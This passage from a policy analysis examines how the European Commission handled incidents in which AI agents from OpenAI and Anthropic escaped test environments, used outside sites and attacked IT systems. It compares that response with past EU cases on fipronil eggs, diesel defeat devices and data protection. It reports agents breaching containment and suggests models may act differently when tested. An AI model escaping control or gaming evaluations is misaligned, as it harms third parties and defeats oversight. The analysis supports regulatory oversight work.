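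The Commission's notices and Rapporteur's report, which Uuk summarises, suggest that there were two rounds of requests. The October articles in Punto Informatico and IT之家 both say the questions covered security measures, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August round covered the same subjects, so the articles were probably about requests the companies had already received. The panel can't have suggested the August questions at a meeting held more than six weeks later.

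The second round of requests went out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen announced it to journalists in Lisbon. The European Commission confirms in its notice of 25 November that the panel contributed questions to these requests after its special meeting.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | About 24 August | 6 November |
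| Recipients | More than 30 companies, about 10 of them for the safety questions | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subjects | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release; copyright and training data for other companies | Every breach of containment, effects in the EU, changes to risk assessment and security, and whether new models are harder to monitor |
| Panel's part | None known | Contributed questions |
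| Position in November | Companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers | No answers announced |

The panel probably influenced the question about monitoring, since its members had discussed that subject on 9 October. The other questions are more basic. In November the AI Office was still asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission can also open investigations. Nearly a month after the first headlines that an investigation had begun, she described one as a possible later step.

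### No public alert, evaluation or measure

The Commission's notices up to 25 November mention no qualified alert, no evaluation of a model by the AI Office and no order to restrict one. The 25 November notice says the AI Office told panel members about its "first enforcement actions", but it describes only the requests for information. There could still be an unpublished alert, because the rules don't clearly require the Commission to announce one.

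If the panel had adopted a complete alert on 9 October, the AI Office would have had until 23 October to decide whether to use its powers, unless it asked for more information. It actually sent its questions on 6 November, two weeks after that deadline. An alert might have saved some time but might not have led to a stronger response, because the AI Office could have answered it with the same request for information.

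The panel also had little reason to collect 31 votes for a formal warning about incidents that the AI Office was already examining. Members could influence the case without a vote by contributing questions, although this didn't set a deadline as an alert does.

The panel was also still getting organised. Its members first met in person on 23 November, 175 days after the Commission appointed them. They spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office invited them to suggest other subjects. At that stage, the panel could help with questions about known incidents, but it would have struggled to find an unknown one by itself.

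### Which incidents the companies reported

The Commission received some incident reports that the Act may not require, and at least one company didn't send a report even though the Act may have required it to.

On 7 September the Commission said that it had received an incident report about AI agents' activity on a German website, according to Anantam IAS's *EU AI Act*, a study note for Indian civil service candidates. News reports said that experimental agents had used a publicly editable programming wiki while working on test tasks. The account was unverified and the Commission made no finding. A day later, Hennis (2026) argued in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report. Both sources are weak, but they probably concern the same report.

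A company may prefer to report too much, because reporting takes little effort and failing to report can lead to a fine. Yet OpenAI sent no formal report about RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), adding that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents the missing report as a breach of the rules, but the article notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

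The RubyGems incident is hard to classify under the Act's definition of a serious incident. Four days without new registrations is a disruption, but not an irreversible one, and a site for programmers may not count as critical infrastructure. The malicious files might have caused serious harm to property, though nobody has publicly shown that they did. OpenAI's best argument is therefore that the incident wasn't serious in the legal sense.

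That argument is weaker under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI had confirmed its agents' role by 12 September, and on 18 September the Commission's spokesperson said there was still no formal report. If the incident counted as such a breach, the deadline had passed. The Commission had no enforcement powers in May, but that would not help OpenAI, because the failure to report continued after those powers began.

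When journalists in Lisbon asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, Virkkunen said they had. OpenAI may have sent a RubyGems report after September, or she may have meant the other incidents. She also said the reports didn't give the Commission an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

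A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of its model's involvement gives little protection if the company isn't checking for it. RubyGems closed registrations on 12 May, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in the incident four months later. Requiring developers to keep complete logs of their agents' connections to outside systems, and to review them within a fixed time, would improve the Commission's overall view of incidents more than shortening the reporting deadline from five days to three.

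The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to classify news reports, filed Virkkunen's August warning about escaped models as a "hazard", its label for plausible harm that hasn't happened yet (*EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments*, 2026). The AI Act, by contrast, has no reporting duty for hazards as such.

### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

Because the companies were testing these agents, they could argue that the Act doesn't apply, citing Article 3's exclusion of models in research and development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment of sale, and that experts haven't agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. An escape is also hard to describe as a release, because the developer hasn't offered the agent to the company whose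 server it enters.

But Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would add little if the duties began only at release. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the long first phase of training, until the model is retired. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat that run as the start of a model's life cycle.

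A Commission official took a narrower position in October. According to Punto Informatico, the official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

If the duties begin with pre-training, a company that runs a dangerous agent on a badly isolated computer is in breach even if the agent never gets out. On the official's account, however, the company's carelessness matters under the Act only once it has effects in Europe. A near miss would then fall outside the Act, and so might an attack by an agent on only a firm in Texas.

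The narrower position is easier to defend politically, since nobody wants the AI Office to supervise every experiment. It's less secure legally, because the Act's definitions depend on release, not effects. The Commission could find some support in recital 97, under which the duties for models shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that copies customer files from another company does affect people's rights, so the exemption no longer fits. But recitals aren't binding, and this one wasn't written with escaped agents in mind.

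The question is easier if the model that escaped was already on sale. IT之家 names two of the Anthropic models as Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7. If customers in the Union could use either one when the test took place, Anthropic couldn't rely on the exclusion for unreleased models in that model's case. It could still argue that the test itself was research, but the Commission could answer that a fault found in a test is likely to exist in the copies customers use.

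Even if the Act covers an unreleased model, the Commission's fastest power, ordering a withdrawal from the market, is of little use because the model is not on the market. A safeguard inside the laboratory would help more. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. Under the Act, this would be a measure to reduce a systemic risk, so the Commission would first have to consult the Board and evaluate the model. Pandit also noted that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another one.

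The AI Office can also question signatories about their commitments under the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Office does not have to prove that a particular test fell under the Act before asking whether they did so. The November questions about changes to risk assessment and security take this approach.

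The August round also avoided the dispute, because providers of released models clearly have duties on the subjects it covered: security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The November questions about every breach of containment are riskier, because a company could refuse to answer about models it never released. The Commission could then fine it, and a court would have to decide how far the Act reaches. Punto Informatico notes that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies.

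Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission already has the powers it needs. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, test them independently and demand safeguards, but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. However, the dangerous models he speaks of restricting or recalling are those "placed on the EU market", which leaves open what the Commission can do about an agent that only its developer uses.

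### Cooperation or delay

The same 130 days can look like a regulator working well with others or like one that did too little.

On the favourable reading, the law worked before the Commission could enforce it. Two American companies told European officials about embarrassing incidents before telling the public. The Commission sent formal questions in August, within weeks of gaining its powers and while much of Brussels was on holiday. In September it briefed national governments, and it used the panel's expertise in its next set of questions. No authorities are known to have fought over the case, and the lack of a market surveillance authority in six countries didn't delay it. The Commission also told Euractiv in September that it was assessing recent security improvements at the laboratories, so its conversations with them may have had practical results.

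A critical reading is that four months of questions is a poor response to agents that had already attacked outside companies. Risto Uuk wrote in September that information requests were a "necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". Developers had begun calling for slower development by 11 September, but a week later a Commission spokesperson still said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

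The timing strengthens the criticism. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The first three months ended on 2 November, four days before the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves.

Both readings are partly right. There is good evidence that cooperation worked for sharing information, at least about the incidents that the companies chose to disclose, but the evidence on speed favours the critics. The Act didn't require the AI Office to wait for the Board or the panel before asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It could have sent those questions on 3 August, and the panel could have added more technical ones later. The Commission might answer that the companies were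 already reporting to it informally, but Virkkunen herself complained in November that those reports didn't add up to an overall picture.

### Which kind of delay it was

For the first 17 days, the Commission was responsible for the models but couldn't compel anyone to answer, because its power to do so only began on 2 August. Now that the power is in force, this gap won't recur.

From August onwards, the best explanation is that the responsible body, the AI Office, was slow. No national authority is known to have claimed the case, and neither the Board nor the panel could veto the questions. A generous schedule, with six weeks for companies to answer and a month for the AI Office to study the replies, would have taken 72 days. On 9 November, 77 days after the August requests, Virkkunen said that the AI Office was still analysing the answers, which isn't surprising given how small its safety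 unit is.

Legal doubt may have contributed to the delay. If officials weren't sure whether the Act covered an accident in a laboratory, and so whether any authority was responsible for it, they had a reason to begin with general questions about released models. No official has given this as a reason. More staff would speed up the analysis of replies but wouldn't settle what the Act covers. The Commission could reduce the doubt by adding an example of an escape during testing to its guidelines, although a court could still disagree.

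It's also possible that the delay did no harm. There is no public evidence that earlier questions would have prevented any damage by an agent in Europe. The November open letter says that AI systems attacked European IT systems during the incidents, but not that the Commission could have stopped those attacks in time.

Other warnings could go differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, want to keep their European customers and came forward about the incidents in July. A company that hadn't signed the Code or told the Commission anything would have tested the Commission's ability to discover incidents itself, and the long silence over RubyGems suggests that this is its weakest point. As far as the public knows, the panel's vote, the AI Office's two-week limit and the Commission's power to restrict a model haven't been used.

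## Earlier European warnings that passed through shared authority

The public record contains no qualified alert, so the best evidence of how one might be handled comes from older European warning arrangements. In 2017 national food authorities knew about contaminated eggs for weeks before they told the rest of the Union. The Commission's scientists measured suspicious diesel emissions years before anybody acted. In data protection, one national authority leads a case on behalf of many. In finance, whoever receives a formal recommendation about a systemic risk must act on it or explain why they have not.

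### Contaminated eggs in 2017

Chickfriend, a small Dutch firm, killed mites in poultry houses with fipronil, an insecticide that EU law bans for use on animals kept for food. National authorities and the Commission warn each other about dangerous food through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF). Under the rules of the time, a country that learned of a serious risk had 48 hours to send an alert, and the Commission had 24 hours to pass it on. Belgium took 48 days to send its alert about the fipronil.

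| Date | What happened | Days since Belgium's first finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Dutch food authority receives a tip about fipronil in poultry houses | |
| 2 June 2017 | Belgian food agency learns that eggs may contain fipronil | 0 |
| 20 July 2017 | Belgium notifies the other countries through RASFF | 48 |
| 22 July 2017 | Dutch authority blocks farms and takes samples | 50 |
| 31 July 2017 | Dutch authority warns the public | 59 |
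| 21 August 2017 | Commission confirms that the eggs have affected 20 Member States and three other countries | 80 |

The first and last Belgian dates come from Agence Europe's *Flashback to Fipronil contaminated eggs saga* and from Sciensano, Belgium's public health institute.

The Dutch had the earlier warning. According to a motion in the Dutch parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Fipronil in eieren* (2017), the tip named Chickfriend, and the food authority opened a criminal inquiry without testing any eggs. The authority's inspector general replied that the tip concerned the cleaning of stables and gave no reason to think fipronil could reach eggs (NL Times' *Nov '16 fipronil report had nothing to do with eggs*, 2017). But according to the motion, the EU's food safety agency had already established that it could. The European commissioner for health later told Parliament that investigators had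 found fipronil in samples kept since September 2016, so the evidence probably existed when the tip arrived (he is quoted in FoodNavigator's *Almost 600 fipronil alerts in RASFF*, 2017).

Other organisations also received signals. *Onderzoek fipronil in eieren* (Winnie Sorgdrager, 2018), the official Dutch inquiry, reports that in March 2017 customs officers at Schiphol airport opened a parcel from China that was labelled as printer accessories but also held bottles of fipronil for the owner of Chickfriend's Belgian supplier. The same month, a poultry industry body published a survey in which farmers rated Chickfriend's treatment the second most effective against mites.

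Dutch supervision was badly suited to combining this information. One inspectorate oversaw the trade in pest-control chemicals, and the food authority oversaw their use on farms. A private body with eight inspectors checked the eggs of about 900 farms. The food authority's poultry teams didn't look at food safety and had no regular contact with the egg inspectors. In June and July 2017, after Belgium had started asking questions, the inspectorate and the food authority still had to settle which of them should take the lead.

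Shared authority doesn't explain all of the Dutch delay. Sorgdrager later told members of parliament that departments within the food authority had passed the signals around without any of them taking the signals up, according to Pluimveeweb's *Sorgdrager*. Pluimveeweb's *Sorgdrager geeft iedereen een veeg uit de pan* reports that her inquiry also blamed years of budget cuts. A single food authority with the same staff and habits might also have lost the tip.

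In June, Belgium stopped some companies from selling eggs but didn't tell its neighbours. It kept the discovery of tainted eggs secret because of a fraud investigation, according to Carmichael's *Belgium accuses Netherlands of tainted eggs cover-up* (2017). Secrecy can stop suspects from destroying evidence, but Belgium could have told other food authorities in confidence. The Commission insisted that countries must report a threat to human health immediately (Medical Xpress, *EU says Belgium took weeks to notify tainted egg discovery*, 2017). Belgium's agriculture minister responded by accusing the Dutch of keeping quiet since November. According to his chronology in VRT NWS's *Agriculture Minister angry with Dutch*, the Belgian food agency suspected a Dutch source by mid-June.

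Belgium could also argue that the danger was too small for an alert. The legal maximum was 0.005 milligrams per kilogram, as Just Food reports, and the worst Belgian egg contained 0.92, more than 180 times as much. But contamination in most of the eggs was far below the level that could make somebody ill. A director in the Commission's health department called the affair a case of non-compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament committee slams RASFF over Fipronil tainted eggs*. Providers of AI models can similarly argue that an incident was not "serious".

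The network worked quickly once Belgium had used it. The Dutch authority began blocking farms within two days and eventually shut about 180 of them temporarily. By mid-September, countries had exchanged nearly 600 follow-up messages about where the eggs had gone. According to EFSA's *Fipronil*, testing that autumn found 742 samples over the legal limit out of more than 5,000, most of them from suspect farms or products. The egg affair was unusual, because hardly any of the roughly 3,800 new notifications RASFF carried in 2017 became a scandal, though more than 900 were alerts about serious risks. Authorities that use a shared system every week know whom to call and what to send.

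The AI Act has the same weakness as the egg case, because the first authority to learn of a problem decides whether to pass it on. A Belgian cybersecurity team that found traces of an AI agent in a hospital network might withhold them to protect a criminal investigation, as the food agency did. The Act also lacks the egg case's strength, a shared alert system like RASFF, so a provider's report about a model stops at the AI Office unless the Office chooses to circulate it. But the Act does avoid the kind of dispute that two governments had that August, because neither has the power to restrict a model and so neither could be blamed for failing to.

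### Diesel emissions before 2015

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. European authorities had known about a gap between test and road emissions for about a decade.

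The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry to find out why the Commission and the Member States hadn't acted on the gap between diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions in laboratory tests and on the road. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) found that both had known about the gap since 2004 or 2005 at the latest. Studies by the Commission's Joint Research Centre confirmed it from 2010 onwards.

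Nearly everyone who knew about the gap between laboratory and road emissions, including independent test organisations and environmental groups, blamed an unrealistic laboratory test that manufacturers had learned to exploit, rather than fraud. But the Joint Research Centre came close to finding the fraud. On 30 April 2012 one of its staff emailed colleagues about a diesel car that met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the maker had tuned the car to the test. The department's director-general later testified that nobody had told him. In 2013 the research centre published a report that mentioned the possible use of defeat devices, and again nobody followed it up. The American accusation came more than three years after the email.

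The Commission and the national authorities each had a reason to leave defeat devices to the other. The Commission held that only Member States had a duty to look for them. It could ask national authorities how cars' emission controls worked at low temperatures, but never did. The national authorities ran only the official test, often in the manufacturers' own laboratories. Only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval. Manufacturers could choose which of the 28 countries to apply to, so an authority known for questioning them closely would presumably have lost business.

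The Commission said in its defence that it had no clear indication of defeat devices. The 2012 email does look like a clearer warning in hindsight than it was at the time, since officials exchange many odd test results and most have innocent explanations. The committee replied that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought" and classed the inaction as maladministration. That seems right, because asking a national authority for documents would have taken the Commission very little effort.

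The remedy was also delayed. The research centre concluded in November 2010 that portable equipment could measure emissions reliably on the road. According to the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), the Commission launched a working group in January 2011, and national representatives approved a road test in October 2015. The test became compulsory for all new cars only in September 2019. More than half of the group's participants came from the industry, and they kept reopening questions the group had settled. Six governments, including those of France, Italy and Spain, also blocked the required majority in an earlier vote.

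The American agency asked Volkswagen to justify its emission strategies, which led to the company's admission. In Europe no authority had asked any manufacturer for such an explanation. A 2018 EU law, in force since September 2020, now lets the Commission test cars itself, order recalls across the Union and fine manufacturers.

The AI Act gave the Commission comparable powers over models from the start, so it can't respond to a warning about a model by saying that the Member States are responsible. It could still say so for many AI systems, which national authorities oversee. As with the earlier warnings, the scientists who notice a problem are separate from the officials who decide what to do. A qualified alert, which starts a deadline, should be harder to lose than an email, but an informal message from a panel member could also be lost.

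An AI model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test, much as the Volkswagens did. In its 2017 guidance on defeat devices, the Commission advised testers to vary test conditions unpredictably, and evaluators of AI models could do the same.

### Data protection since 2018

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, puts one national authority in charge of each company's cross-border cases. This "lead" authority is in the country where the company has its main European office, which for Meta, Google and many others is Ireland. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

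Three of the Irish authority's largest cases went through every stage.

| Case | Months from complaint or start of inquiry to draft decision | Months from draft to final decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, legal basis for personalised advertising (complaint of May 2018) | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| WhatsApp, information for users (inquiry of December 2018) | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the United States (inquiry of August 2020) | 22 | 10 | 32 |

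The three cases took 119 months in total, and 86 of those passed before the other authorities had a draft to object to. Facebook's court challenge held up the third case for part of that time. Although these cases were among the most disputed, most of the time went on one authority's own work, not on the disputes between authorities that critics often blame for slow enforcement.

The disputes also did some good. In the WhatsApp case, the Irish authority had proposed a fine of 30 to 50 million euros, but it imposed 225 million euros after the Board's decision.

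Under an urgency procedure, any authority can bypass the lead authority and impose measures on its own territory for up to three months if people's rights need urgent protection. It can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, normally within two weeks. In 2021 the Hamburg authority banned Facebook from using certain WhatsApp data, but the Board declined to extend the ban because it didn't think the conditions for urgency were met.

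On 14 July 2023 Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and in late September it referred the matter to the European Data Protection Board. On 27 October the Board told the Irish authority to impose a ban across the whole European Economic Area. The process took 105 days, which is slow for an emergency but far faster than the 55 months of the original Facebook case. Norway could also use everything that the earlier proceedings had established.

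National authorities can act faster still when there is no lead authority. At the end of March 2023, within two weeks of a data leak, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI had no office in the Union at the time, so the Italian authority did not have to defer to another. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes.

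The Union has now reformed the procedure through a regulation adopted in late 2025, which will apply from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate, or 12 for simple cases, and can take up to 12 more months for the most complex ones. Under these limits, the Facebook investigation that took 40 months could have taken at most 27. Legislators agreed on the limits more than seven years after the system began.

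The AI Act has no lead national authority for models and no procedure for objections, so it avoids the second stage, which took 33 months in the three cases. But the first stage took longer, and the Act does nothing to shorten its equivalent. The Commission has no 15-month limit for investigating a model. Outside data protection, no country can act against a model as Norway did against Facebook.

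The Union safeguard procedure for AI systems under national supervision is closer to the data protection model, but it has had fixed deadlines from the start.

### Why some authorities share cases and others don't

Officials in some fields share information willingly while those in others hold it back, and legal duties to cooperate don't explain why. Busuioc (2015), in *Friend or Foe?*, attributed this difference to "turf", the area of work that an organisation regards as its own. She compared Europol, the EU's police agency, with Frontex, its border agency. Both dealt with matters that governments guard jealously, both had boards made up mainly of national representatives, and neither could force a national authority to cooperate. In this "most similar" design, the cases match in most ways but have different outcomes, so the researcher can look for the cause in the few ways they differ.

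Busuioc used documents, earlier studies and 21 interviews with senior people at the agencies and in national services. Police forces were reluctant to send Europol information, and by one estimate up to 80% of exchanges between countries' liaison officers took place outside its formal systems. Border authorities, by contrast, gave Frontex information, staff and equipment and asked for more joint operations.

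Busuioc traces the difference to how cooperation affected national authorities' reputations. The police earn credit by solving cases at home. If they send their data to Europol and Europol solves the case, they give away both the information and the credit. Border guards depended on one another, because once internal border checks ended, a failure in Greece could become a problem in Sweden. When Frontex ran an operation, the host country stayed in charge and the extra officers came from other national services, so nobody "stole" the operation from it.

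Agencies that publicise their successes to win cooperation, as Europol did, therefore risk discouraging it. A police force that already fears losing its cases will see each success as further evidence that the fear is justified.

Busuioc's study covers two agencies and draws on 21 interviews, so it can't rule out other explanations. Much of its evidence about police motives also comes from Europol staff, who may find it convenient to blame the police. Busuioc saw a plan to give Frontex its own border guards as a further test. National officials already opposed the plan, and one predicted that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex". Frontex has since recruited its own uniformed officers, so researchers can now check whether cooperation has suffered.

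The Act removes most of the cause of turf disputes over AI models, because national authorities never had cases against model providers that the Commission could take away. But a national authority also gains little by handing over its evidence. If the Lithuanian regulator spends two months showing that a chemistry tutor's fault lies in the underlying model, the AI Office will take the case and probably the credit. Busuioc's argument implies that the regulator would be tempted to close the case after making the small firm add a filter.

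Chatbots are a harder case because the AI Omnibus moved oversight of many of them from national authorities to the AI Office. Some national regulators may feel they have lost part of their job and may be slower to pass on what they notice.

The scientific panel's help for national authorities looks more like Frontex, since three experts advise and the national authority keeps control of its case. When the AI Office announces a measure, it could also name the authority that first spotted the fault. This would require no extra resources, and it might be a small regulator's main reward for sending the evidence.

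### The European Systemic Risk Board

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board after the financial crisis of 2008 to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Its voting members are mostly the governors of the national central banks. Like the scientific panel, it can warn but can't compel anyone. Its warnings describe a danger, and its recommendations propose a response. The recipient of a recommendation, which may be a government, a supervisor or the EU itself, must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. If the Board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Council of the EU.

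Staff of the Board and its member institutions grade the answers on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, and a well-explained refusal can earn a good grade. In the published assessments, most recipients have received high grades. That is encouraging, but the grades measure whether recipients did what the Board asked or gave a good reason not to, and can't show whether the financial system became safer.

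In December 2011 the Board recommended that every Member State make one authority or committee responsible for overseeing the stability of its financial system, with legislation in force by July 2013. Most countries complied within a few years, but Spain set up its committee only in 2019 and Italy in December 2023, 12 years after the recommendation. The duty to explain did not make either government act quickly. Their central banks already had some of the relevant powers, so the gap in oversight was smaller than the dates suggest.

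The Board's work on housing shows the difference between its warnings and its recommendations. In November 2016 it published warnings about risky mortgage lending in eight countries, which didn't have to respond. Almost three years later, in September 2019, it published recommendations to six of the eight because it thought they still hadn't done enough. Some countries acted quickly after a recommendation. The Board adopted one for Germany on 2 December 2021, and on 12 January 2022 the German supervisor announced extra capital requirements for banks, including one for home loans. The supervisor had probably been preparing the measure already, so the recommendation may only have hastened it.

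A qualified alert resembles the Board's warnings more than its recommendations, because the panel doesn't have to propose a response and the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons. Unlike the Board's financial warnings, alerts have a time limit under the AI Act.

### A duty to act on an alert or explain

The AI Office could have a similar duty. Within the existing two-week deadline, it would either use one of the Commission's powers over the provider or send the panel written reasons for closing the alert. The AI Board would receive at least a summary. The Commission could introduce the duty by amending its regulation on the panel, with the Member States' approval.

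The diesel case is the best argument for requiring officials to give written reasons when they decide not to act. If an official had been required to explain in writing in 2012 why the Commission would do nothing about a car that was clean only between 20 and 30 °C, the answer would have been that this was the Member States' job, and a superior might have noticed that the Member States weren't doing it. The EMIS committee also found missing minutes and gaps in the Commission's archives, and accused the Commission of deliberately delaying documents. Written reasons from the time would have made the committee's inquiry easier and perhaps unnecessary.

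But the research centre's email wasn't a formal warning, so a rule limited to formal warnings wouldn't have covered it. The AI Office could partly close this gap by logging every written concern from a panel member and sending a short reply.

The egg case supports the proposal less. For 48 days the Commission didn't know there was a problem, so it couldn't have explained its inaction. A duty to explain would have had to bind the Dutch and Belgian authorities. The equivalent in the AI Act would be a duty on national authorities and cybersecurity teams to pass on signs of a faulty model within a few days, or to record why they hadn't. This duty may matter more than what the AI Office does with an alert, since an alert needs evidence and much of it will come from those authorities and teams.

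Giving reasons for closing each alert would take little staff time. If each closure took one official three working days and the panel sent ten alerts a year, the total would be 30 working days, or about six weeks of one person's time in a unit of more than 40 people. The panel would probably send fewer than ten, because each alert needs 31 votes.

A better objection is that officials would write cautious, empty reasons, particularly if they expected a court to read them. "The evidence doesn't currently justify the use of formal powers" would technically comply with the rule. The financial system has some protection against this because central bank governors assess the answers, and finance ministries dislike getting a poor assessment from them. The panel has less standing, and the Commission appoints its members. The reasons could also go to the AI Board, whose members the Commission can't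 ignore so easily, and the rule could require the AI Office to say which facts it doubted.

The AI Office could most easily evade this duty by taking a minor step. A request for information counts as using the Commission's powers, so the AI Office could answer an alert by sending the provider six questions with a two-month deadline. It would owe the panel no explanation, and the case could then stall, as the Irish cases did before the first draft. The Systemic Risk Board deals with this by setting deadlines and later checking what the recipient has done. The AI Office could similarly be required to report to the panel every 60 days after an alert, until it closes the case, on what it has learned and what it will do next. In an urgent case, the panel could ask in the alert for a shorter interval, such as a week.
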